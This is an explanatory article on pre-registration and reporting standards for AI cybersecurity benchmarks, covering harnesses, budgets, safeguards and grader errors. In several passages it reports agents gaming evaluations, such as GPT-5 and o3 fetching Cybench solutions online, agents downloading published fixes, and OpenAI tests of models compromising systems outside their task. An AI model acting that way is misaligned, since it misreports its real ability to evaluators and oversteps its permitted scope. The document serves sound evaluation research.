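# Pre-registration and reporting standards for comparing AI systems on security benchmarks

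## What a comparison on a security benchmark claims

A security benchmark is a fixed set of computer-security tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately weak website or reproducing a known flaw in a program, with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers and AI companies run AI systems on the tasks, count the successes and publish the counts side by side. They then use the counts to claim that one system beats another. Reporting standards set out what researchers should disclose about such a comparison, and a pre-registration is a time-stamped plan for it, deposited before anyone knows the results. The value of both depends on how attempts at the tasks are turned into published scores.

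### Models, harnesses and agents

Most of the systems contain a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model returns one response to one prompt and cannot open a file or contact a web server. The software around it, called the harness (some authors say scaffold), gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, and manages the context, which is the text the model works from at each step. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are harnesses. One harness can often work with several models.

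An agent is a model and a harness running together in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the result feeds into the next proposal. Other authors use the word more loosely. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, found it applied to anything from one model with tools to a team of models with separate planners and critics. "Harness" also has a second meaning. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and records results, which is separate from the software that drives the model.

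### One run, from task to verdict

The 40 tasks in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) come from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants exploit a planted weakness to obtain a secret string, the flag. In one task, MOTP, the prompt names a server and lists its source files. The agent can read copies of the files, but they contain a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the server. The model writes a shell command, and the harness runs it in an isolated container and adds the output to the model's memory for the next round.

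An agent that solves MOTP finds in one file that the username and password are both "admin". In another, it finds that the check on the one-time password uses a loose comparison, which accepts a true-or-false value in place of the correct code. It sends the server a request that exploits both mistakes, receives the flag and submits it. A program compares the submission with the answer key and records 1 or 0.

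The verdict is the recorded pass or fail for one attempt at one task. The grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, assigns the verdict by checking the attempt against the ground truth. The ground truth is a list of correct answers or of real vulnerabilities.

The details differ between benchmarks. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran agents on 104 web-application challenges from the security company XBOW. For each run, they started the vulnerable application and planted a fresh random flag, so that memorising a published flag would not help. They confined the agent to a sandbox, gave it the target's web address, and stopped it when the run reached a fixed cost in dollars. They counted the challenge as solved only if the transcript contained the planted flag.

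Each agent attempted the benchmark twice, and the results show why a score should be reported with the number of attempts behind it. Codex CLI with GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 challenges in each pass, so its pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, was 67% both times. But it solved 81 challenges at least once, so its pass@2 was 78%. In general, pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts, and it cannot fall as k grows. The agent solved only 59 challenges both times. For 22 challenges, about a fifth of the benchmark, the result depended on which of two identical attempts was counted.

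### The main kinds of benchmark

Cybench and the XBOW set both use planted flags. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that XBOW paid outside penetration-testing firms to write original challenges, so that no model could have been trained on them before their release.

Other benchmarks start from known flaws in real software. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built CVE-Bench from 40 critical entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An agent passes if it achieves any one of eight kinds of damage, such as logging in as the administrator or creating a file where no user should be able to. The agent gets the public description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects, and the agent must write an input that triggers the flaw. According to Yan's *Patterns for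 Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the input has to crash the unpatched program and run cleanly on the patched one.

BountyBench uses 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and sets separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching them. EVMbench has the same three types of task for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often hold money. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the benchmark's graders check an agent's audit report against flaws that human auditors listed, run tests on its patches, and replay its attacks on a fresh local blockchain isolated from live networks.

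Unlike the other benchmarks, CAGE Challenge 4 has no pass or fail. It simulates a military network with five software defenders, and the organisers deduct points when an attacker does damage or ordinary users cannot work. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* defines a defender's score as its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps. Scores are usually negative, and the highest score wins.

A score of 60% on one of these benchmarks can't be directly compared with 60% on another. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists several of them in a table, with the warning that they are "not a common scale".

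### Who relies on the comparisons

As a chief information security officer buying products, Waisman had struggled to tell which ones deserved his team's time, and he wanted vendors to show numbers. His post gave his own company's number as 85%. Developers also use the scores when they decide how tightly to restrict a model. OpenAI presents EVMbench as a way to track emerging cyber risks, and also describes the monitoring and access controls it was preparing. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a CVE-Bench score of 90.0% from the system card, or safety document, for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

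Governments also compare AI systems. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a mandate to assess the capabilities of American and foreign systems. In its reports, CAISI draws conclusions about countries from benchmark scores. For example, in the evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, NIST put the American lead at roughly eight months.

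### What the sentence assumes

In a table comparing the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking with others, NIST gives Anthropic's Opus 4 a score of 66.7 on CVE-Bench and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 65.6. "Opus 4 beats GPT-5 on CVE-Bench" is a correct reading of those two numbers. (On Cybench, in the same table, GPT-5 leads by 73.5 to 46.9.) Anyone who repeats such a sentence as a finding about the two systems takes four things for granted:

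- the names identify the configurations that produced the scores;
- the verdicts behind the scores are right;
- the gap is larger than chance would produce;
- nobody picked the comparison after seeing the results.

A configuration is everything that produced a score: the model and its checkpoint (the particular saved state of the network), the harness, prompt, tools, budget, safeguards and network access. Tables identify a configuration by a short name, its row label. In the table by Dhakal and colleagues, "Codex" stands for version 0.142.5 of a harness, running GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with at most $0.75 to spend per challenge. Elsewhere, a reader could take "Codex" for a model, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) points out that GPT-5.3-Codex is a model and Codex CLI a harness. The confusion matters because changing the harness alone can change a score. It can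 also arise within a single chart. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) plots CyberGym scores that developers reported for their own closed models next to its own scores for open models run in Claude Code.

A benchmark's verdicts can be wrong because an agent looked up the solution or because the ground truth is mistaken. NIST reports that CAISI, reading transcripts of Cybench runs, found three cases in which GPT-5 had obtained a solution from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. The grader recorded passes because the submitted strings were correct. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) examined part of EVMbench and judged four of its high-severity vulnerabilities impossible to exploit. It says one of the attacks needs a subtraction to wrap around below zero, which the contract's compiler prevents. If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent gains credit for reporting those four and loses it for correctly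 leaving them out. OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI auditing tools, so it has an interest in the matter, but it gives technical reasons that others can check.

Chance is easiest to see in repeated runs of the same system. Pi, another harness in the study by Dhakal and colleagues, solved 58 challenges with GPT-5 in its first pass and 46 in its second, with nothing changed. That difference of 12 is as large as Codex's lead over Pi in the first pass. Codex won the second pass by 24, so its lead is probably real, but one pass would have been weak evidence for it. On CAGE Challenge 4, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, re-ran two published defenders several times and obtained 95% intervals about twenty points wide, while first and second place on the official leaderboard are 4.65 points apart.

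The same study shows how a comparison could be chosen after the results are known. Pi beat the third harness, OpenCode, by 58 to 57 in the first pass. OpenCode won the second by 54 to 46, and it also won on challenges solved at least once, by 67 to 65. An author who preferred Pi could have reported only the first pass, and every number would have been true. Dhakal and colleagues reported all of these results. A reader who sees only one column of results usually cannot tell whether there were others. A pre-registered plan helps because it specifies in advance which comparison to report.

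### Row labels and verdicts can both change later

Both the paper reporting a comparison and the benchmark it uses can change after publication. A paper version is one of the dated, numbered texts (v1, v2 and so on) of a preprint, a paper that its authors post online themselves and can replace. A benchmark version is one release of a benchmark's tasks, environments and grader. CVE-Bench has had at least three versions. *CyberEvolver* reports that v2.0 fixed validity problems in the original and that v2.1.0 replaced one accepted attack outcome, uploading an arbitrary file, with a more clearly defined one, running code on the server. The 90.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex was measured on v1.0, so it cannot be compared directly with a newer system's score on v2.1.0.

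A result "relabelled" between versions can mean one with a new row label or one with new verdicts. The table below shows an original result and two different revisions of it, using invented systems and an invented benchmark of four tasks.

| Paper version | Row label | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Alder | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 of 4 |
| v1 | Birch | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 of 4 |
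| v2 with a new row label | Alder | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 of 4 |
| v2 with a new row label | Birch Mini | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 of 4 |
| v2 with new verdicts | Alder | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 of 4 |
| v2 with new verdicts | Birch | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 of 4 |

The new row label doesn't change the scores or the ranking, but it removes the claim about Birch. The authors may have run Birch Mini all along and mistyped its name in v1, in which case v2 corrects the error. They may instead have run Birch, in which case v2 introduced the error. The scores are the same either way, so only the records of the runs can show which model was tested.

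Rescoring the runs, which means assigning new verdicts to attempts already made, reversed the result here without changing any names. The authors found that Alder's pass on Task 3 was false and that the grader had wrongly rejected Birch's answer to Task 4. Withdrawing a task has a similar effect because it removes a verdict from every row. If the authors had dropped Task 3 from v1 and changed nothing else, Alder and Birch would have tied at 2 of 3.

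The figures reported for EVMbench have changed without a change in the benchmark's name. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported 120 vulnerabilities and a 72% exploit success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's announcement, dated 18 February 2026, now gives 117 vulnerabilities and 71.0% for the same model, with no note of a change.

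## What the name of a tested system has to specify

Every part of a configuration can affect the score, so it helps to think of a benchmark result as a function of all of them:

score = f(checkpoint, harness and version, prompt, tools, budget, attempts, safeguards, network access)

A row label normally gives one or two of these eight inputs. A reader can attribute the gap between two rows to the model only if the other seven inputs match or matter too little to explain the gap. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these inputs and found that they vary widely. In a test by government bodies, doubling the token limit made almost no difference. In another study, runs listed under the same model name scored 9.4% on Cybench in one set and 87.2% in a later set.

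### Seven configurations in one study

In their study of the XBOW challenges, Dhakal and colleagues changed one thing at a time, as far as they could. They held the model at GPT-5 and swapped the harness, then kept the best harness and changed the prompt, and finally went back to the default prompt and changed the model. They ran each configuration through all 104 challenges twice.

| Harness | Model | Prompt | Cap per challenge | Solved in pass 1 | Solved in pass 2 | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
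|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | default | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | default | $0.75 | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | GPT-5 | default | $0.75 | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | detailed security prompt | $0.75 | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | whole-system security prompt | $0.75 | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | default | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 92 | $50.49 |
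| Codex | GPT-5.5 | default | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 99 | $69.53 |

Five of the seven rows could carry the label "Codex", and five could carry the label "GPT-5". A single pass labelled "Codex" could score anywhere from 58 to 96, and one labelled "GPT-5" anywhere from 46 to 70.

If the agents were equally good, chance would rarely produce first-pass leads as large as Codex's over OpenCode and Pi. McNemar's test, which uses only the challenges that one agent solved and the other missed, gave p-values of 0.015 and 0.023. But Codex also spent about 2.3 times as much per pass, even though all three agents had the same $0.75 cap. OpenCode and Pi gave up sooner on challenges they were failing, which saved money but gave them fewer chances to recover. A report should therefore give the actual spending as well as the cap. Codex may also have had an advantage because OpenAI makes both Codex and every model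 in the study.

The two security prompts didn't help. With the detailed prompt, Codex solved 6 fewer challenges than with its default prompt in the first pass and 12 fewer in the second. With the whole-system prompt, it solved 10 fewer and then 2 fewer. Both prompts also raised the cost. Two passes are too few to conclude that security prompts do harm, because the score with the whole-system prompt changed by 8 between passes. But the results are reason enough to test the default prompt before crediting a special prompt for a good result.

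The spending cap was raised along with the model, and the average rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. To test how much the extra money mattered, every GPT-5.5 solve that had cost more than $0.75 was discarded. That left 89 solved challenges, more than GPT-5 had solved in two passes combined, so most of the gain seems to come from the model.

### Crediting an architecture

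Many papers on automated penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) introduce an architecture, meaning a harness with parts built for security work. MAPTA divides the job between a coordinator, a sandbox agent and a validator that requires a working proof. PentestGPT V2 gives the model 38 tools, estimates how hard a task is and searches through a tree of possible attacks. MAPTA's published XBOW score is 76.9% with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's is 85.0% with GPT-5.2.

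PentestGPT V2's 8.1-point lead over the other architecture could come entirely from the newer model, but a table that left out the models would make it look like an effect of the architecture. Plain Codex, which has none of the architectures' special parts, gained 12.5 points when Dhakal and colleagues switched it from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and doubled its cap.

An author needs a matched plain-agent baseline to separate the two effects. This is an ordinary coding agent that runs the same model as the specialised system on a comparable budget. Dhakal and colleagues subtract the plain agent's average single-pass score from the published score and call the difference the architecture residual. It is 9.6 points for MAPTA (76.9 minus 67.3) and 5.2 points for PentestGPT V2 (85.0 minus 79.8), so MAPTA has the larger residual despite its lower published score.

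The baseline has to be strong, because almost any harness would look valuable compared with a bare model that can't run commands. Much of the work on a web challenge is writing a script, sending requests, reading the responses and revising the script, and coding agents already do that.

These residuals are rough estimates because they rely on published scores, without a rerun of either system. About 40 of the 104 targets also had to be repaired, so this copy of the benchmark is not identical to the one behind the published scores. MAPTA leads by 10 challenges, while Pi's two identical passes differed by 12. However, MAPTA's reported cost was lower, at $0.206 per challenge against $0.266 for plain Codex, so a bigger budget does not explain its lead.

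The number of attempts alone can change which system ranks higher. On pass@2, plain Codex scores 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, above the published scores of both specialised systems. If a table listed Codex at 77.9% and MAPTA at 76.9% without giving the number of attempts, Codex would appear to be the better system.

### Changing only the harness

EVMbench tested 14 configurations. It ran each model only in its maker's harness (Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex CLI), except for GPT-5.2, which it also ran in OpenCode. A gap between Claude and GPT scores could therefore come from the models, the harnesses or both.

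Peng and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the blockchain security company BlockSec, extended the test to 26 configurations on the same 120 vulnerabilities. For three models, they compared the maker's harness with OpenCode. The share of vulnerabilities found was 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points higher with OpenCode in five of six pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked third with OpenCode, where it found 43 vulnerabilities, and fifth with Claude Code, where it found 37.

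The five-of-six result is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the six pairs are GPT-5.3-Codex at four levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Most configurations had a single trial, and some of the Opus 4.5 runs timed out before they produced a report.

Peng and colleagues also found large differences between configurations of the same model that a shorter label would merge. On the exploitation tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at low reasoning effort, 16.7% at medium, 23.6% at high and 29.2% at the highest setting. With only 16 tasks and one run of each, chance may explain much of this variation. But if a table had only one row for "GPT-5.2", its score would depend on which setting the researchers happened to use. With custom tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on detection (37.5%, against 35.0% without them) but lower on exploitation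 (20.8%, against 32.0%).

Even a fully specified configuration may rank differently on other tasks. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts that happened after every model they tested had been released, so no model could have learned about them in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which had ranked second of 26 at detection on EVMbench, ranked last of eight on the real attacks. None of the five configurations that tried to exploit these contracts succeeded on any of them, while the best score on EVMbench's exploitation tasks was 61.1%. However, the conditions were harsher, since the agents worked on a copy of the live blockchain without hints, and an exploit counted only if it made a net profit.

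Coding benchmarks give a better idea of how much of a harness effect could be noise, because researchers have repeated more runs on them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether such gaps are bigger than those from rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses and rerunning the same one each typically changed the result on 13% of tasks.

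No harness was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of them by 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Codex's lead on the XBOW challenges still stands, since it held in both passes. But a harness effect measured with one model can't be assumed to hold for another, and a single run per harness is weak evidence of any effect.

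A harness can also change what an agent does outside its task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily its models compromise systems they are not supposed to touch. The measured tendency fell by as much as 100-fold or more when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with a production harness and system prompt. Because both changed at once, the experiments don't show which caused the drop.

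### Sampling settings and budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led the cybersecurity part of an international exercise in which teams varied the settings of the same agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, another hacking benchmark. They started from shared defaults of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied the token limit, the number of attempts, the prompts, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

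Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither removing a single tool nor changing a single prompt made a significant difference. But temperature and the maximum number of attempts affected the two models differently. Model F's accuracy fell as temperature rose, for example, while Model E's hardly changed. The published account anonymises both models, so outsiders cannot check the result against a named model. UK AISI warns that the exercise had limited statistical power and that more capable models might make better use of extra tokens.

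The teams also read the transcripts and found that the agents had run into virtual machine bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable by other means, but the state of the test environment also affects the score, and it isn't included in any row label.

One recommendation from the exercise was to try out settings on a few tasks first and pick good ones for each model. This allows a fair comparison of the models at their best, but the settings will then differ by design between rows of a table. A comparison at identical settings measures something different, so the report should state which kind it contains.

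Budget mattered much more when Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested more recent models in *Beyond Success Rate*. They gave each agent up to $2.10 per run on 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs per challenge. They then replayed the records as though the cap had been $0.80, counting a run as failed once its spending passed that amount. The agents didn't know their budget, so the replay is a reasonable stand-in for a real run at the lower cap.

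| Model | Cybench score at $0.80 | Cybench score at $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek v4 Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 12 to 20 points when both have the same cap, but the two would look about equal if Opus had a $2.10 cap and DeepSeek had a $0.80 cap. The cap's effect also depends on the kind of task. Kassianik and colleagues ran the same agents on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark in which the agent searches security logs to answer questions about an attack. Doubling DeepSeek's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on that benchmark only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

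### Network access and the route to the model

Liu and Han first let their coding agents use the web. In 71% of those trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub, which hosted the original project. They discarded the runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model. Several security benchmarks have the same weakness, because they use known flaws whose descriptions and patches are public. A score from an agent with open internet access may partly measure how well it searches the web.

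Researchers can confine an agent without being able to prove that it stayed confined. Dhakal and colleagues kept their agents away from the host computer, but they acknowledge that their released data can't show every network destination an agent tried to reach.

Testers also reach models by different routes. Peng and colleagues sent all their requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to other companies' servers. They cite research in which the performance of third-party services differed by up to 47% from that of the official ones, and they can't rule out that this affected their own results. Outages can also affect scores. Six of MiniMax M3's 117 Cybench runs in the cost study ended in connection or server errors, and Kassianik and colleagues scored them as failures because they wanted to measure the model and its provider together. That choice is defensible, but readers need to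 know about it because it could have lowered the score by up to five points.

### Safeguards and account status

AI companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity, so a test may measure those restrictions instead of the model's ability. In the cost study's first set of Cybench runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs and scored 9.4%. Around 20 July 2026, the study's account passed the first tier of Trusted Verification, OpenAI's vetting scheme. Sol then scored 87.2% in a rerun.

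Kassianik and colleagues don't claim that the vetting caused the change. The runs took place on different dates, and OpenAI may have altered something on its servers in between. Their other results support this caution. Of two other models in the family, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 65.8% to 85.5%, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. On the defensive benchmark, Sol dropped from 91.4% to 78.8%. Fewer refusals can't explain a drop, especially as Sol hadn't refused any of those questions the first time. The software that recorded the runs did not log the account's status, so the researchers had to add it themselves. They write that "model names alone are insufficient operating-point identifiers".

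Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before using any tools and scored 0%. On the defensive benchmark it scored 88.4%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the zero to a policy filter, not to a lack of skill. If a table gave only "Fable 5: 0%", readers couldn't tell which of the two caused the score.

### Names that don't match models

One model can have two names. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights and different safeguards. Each section states which one Anthropic tested, but Mythos 5.1 is described as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" in the passage on evaluation methods. The discrepancy matters to anyone reading Mythos 5.1's hacking scores. Members of the public who use Fable 5.1 shouldn't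 expect the same results.

The same document generally takes its figures for competitors' models from what those developers published. Anthropic chose the safeguard settings only for its own models, so two neighbouring rows may differ in safeguards as well as in model.

One name can also cover two models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 at launch passed certain risky requests, including some about hacking, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In the cost study, which used Anthropic's API, the Cybench requests ended in refusals. A score labelled "Fable 5" could therefore reflect Fable 5 itself, Opus 4.8 or a refusal, depending on the request and perhaps on how the tester connected.

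The version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that UK AISI tested has the same name as the public version. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that detect and block misuse. The headline of AISI's own post identifies the tested system only as "GPT-6 Astra".

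Switching the classifiers off is a sensible way to learn what a model could do if they failed, but the result does not describe the product that customers use. "Safeguards off" would be too broad a label, because OpenAI also trains its models to refuse, and disabling a separate classifier does not undo that training. In an incident report about another of its tests, UK AISI described the system more exactly as "GPT-5.6-Sol with cyber classifiers (mechanisms to prevent misuse) disabled".

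The name "Claude Mythos Preview" is ambiguous without a checkpoint. UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, as The Decoder reported, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better, but anyone who quotes either figure should give the checkpoint. The label should also include the token limit, because AISI allowed 100 million tokens in the April test and performance was still improving at that limit.

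Some people argued publicly that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and others that it was clearly ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI says they disagreed partly because they were using the same name for different versions of the model. According to Epoch AI, some benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger April version.

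GPT-5.5's result on the range also changed, from 2 of 10 attempts completed in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. New runs, a larger budget or a new checkpoint could each explain the extra success, and the label "GPT-5.5" does not distinguish among them.

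## How verdicts are assigned and what revising them does

Researchers can compare two configurations that differ only in the model and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the grader can mark individual attempts incorrectly. It can record a success on a task the agent did not solve (a false pass) or a failure on a task the agent did solve (a false failure).

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to breaches of two conditions that a benchmark should meet. The first, task validity, means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. An answer file that the agent can access breaks this condition. The second, outcome validity, means that the grader records a pass if, and only if, the agent solved the task. A test loose enough to pass a faulty program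 breaks it.

### What each kind of grader checks

A planted flag is hard to guess. CAISI searched its Cybench transcripts and found that every model had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and that no guess had worked. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent obtained it. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 and o3 found solutions online, and agents also read a flag that had accidentally been left in a configuration file. A flag check can also produce a false failure, for example when an agent breaks in but submits the flag in an unexpected format. Zhu and colleagues consider that a real failure if the instructions specified the format.

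Crash checks are easier to satisfy by mistake. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent writes a small program to feed test inputs to its target. The agent's program crashes because of its own memory error, and the grader, which checks only for a crash, credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target. CyberGym's two-sided rule would prevent this, because the agent's program would crash with both the patched and unpatched targets. However, the rule can wrongly fail an agent if its input also triggers a second bug in the patched target.

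Other graders inspect the state of the target after the attack. CVE-Bench, for example, checks whether a server has stopped responding. A state check yields a false pass when the agent produces the expected effect by the wrong method, and a false failure when the agent succeeds in a way that the benchmark's developers didn't list.

For patches and other code, the grader usually runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Weak tests let incorrect code pass. Zhu and colleagues cite research on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in which incorrect patches passed on 5.2% of tasks, which they report made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Tests can also go out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites that later changed their layout. The changes broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points.

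When answers are free text, developers often use another language model as the judge. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A", so an agent could pass those tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it.

A judge may also have to match an agent's report against a list of known vulnerabilities, and that list can be wrong. An agent gets credit for reporting a listed flaw even if the flaw doesn't exist, while an agent that finds a real flaw missing from the list gets no credit and may even lose points for a false alarm. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, also warn that a vague entry can match a report about some other flaw of the same type, while an overly specific one can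 exclude an agent that found the right flaw by a different path.

### Correcting a score

Once auditors know which verdicts are wrong, the correction is simple arithmetic:

corrected score = recorded score − false passes + false failures

All the terms are shares of the tasks. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, agent A records 60 passes and agent B records 55. Auditors find 12 false passes for A and 4 for B, and no false failures. A's score falls to 60 − 12 = 48 and B's to 55 − 4 = 51, so B now leads.

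If the auditors had instead found 8 false passes for each agent, both scores would have dropped, but A would still lead by 52 to 47. The grader makes 16 mistakes in 200 verdicts in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the overall error rate of 8% whether correcting the verdicts would change the ranking. That depends on how the mistakes are divided between the agents. An agent's net error is its false passes minus its false failures, and the ranking reverses when the leader's net error exceeds the other agent's by more than the recorded lead. In the first case, A's net error exceeded B's by 8 and its recorded lead was 5, so the ranking reversed.

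Auditors often re-examine only the passes, which can only lower the score, or only the failures, which can only raise it. The direction of a published correction therefore depends partly on which verdicts the auditors checked.

### A replay that changed the leading group

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a replay study that measured an uneven error on τ-bench, which is not a security benchmark. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent deals with a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to change records in a shop's database. The grader checks that the final database matches the one a reference solution would have produced, and that the agent's replies contain certain required text.

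To find the correct final state of the database, the grading function resets it, runs the reference solution on it and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. It never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect grading in τ-bench's own software, which hashes the agent's database before the reset and uses the verdict that the function returns. Chen's harness scored each episode (one run of one task) separately, after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the grader compared that result with itself, and an agent that ended the conversation without changing anything would pass the database check.

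Chen had 4,320 archived episodes: four agents on 30 tasks, with six simulated customers, two customer languages and three repetitions. Chen re-executed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database, without using a model, and compared the result with the reference. Rerunning the agents would not have reproduced the episodes, because the model provider offered neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions. All 33,402 tool responses from the replay matched the archived ones exactly. The replay also gave the same verdicts as before on all 137 episodes that had ended at the step limit, where the defect could not affect them.

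The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Verdicts changed from pass to fail in 1,244 episodes, and none changed the other way.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 | 2 | 1 |
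| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 | 4 | 4 |

DeepSeek's recorded lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.28 points, well within what chance could produce. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus leads DeepSeek by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6. The correction showed that DeepSeek, which had appeared level with the best models, was behind them. It did not establish a new winner, because the two best Qwen models are still too close to separate.

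An agent can gain a false pass only on a task it failed. When a grader passes almost everything, the agents with the most real failures can gain the most points, and the recorded scores bunch near the top. This fits Chen's results, where the two agents with the lowest corrected scores lost the most points when corrected.

The result comes from one author, 30 tasks and one provider. It is strong evidence about these episodes, because the replay is exact, but it doesn't show how common such defects are. Chen attributes the error to the combination of τ-bench's grading function and the separate harness, so another team using the same benchmark might never see it. Two simple checks would have caught it: scoring a finished episode twice and requiring the same verdict, and confirming that grading leaves the database as the agent left it.

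Chen couldn't apply the full set of checks to a second benchmark, because an outside harness couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from its records. Replay requires recorded actions and an environment that researchers can reset. Attacks on a running server may be harder to replay than database edits, since they can depend on timing or on random values that change each session.

### A correction that raised scores

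In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. ELT-Bench, which is also outside security, tests whether agents can load data from several sources into a warehouse and transform it into specified tables. SWE-Agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced 46 of the 203 tables correctly (22.66%). After they corrected the benchmark, the same agent and model scored 66 (32.51%).

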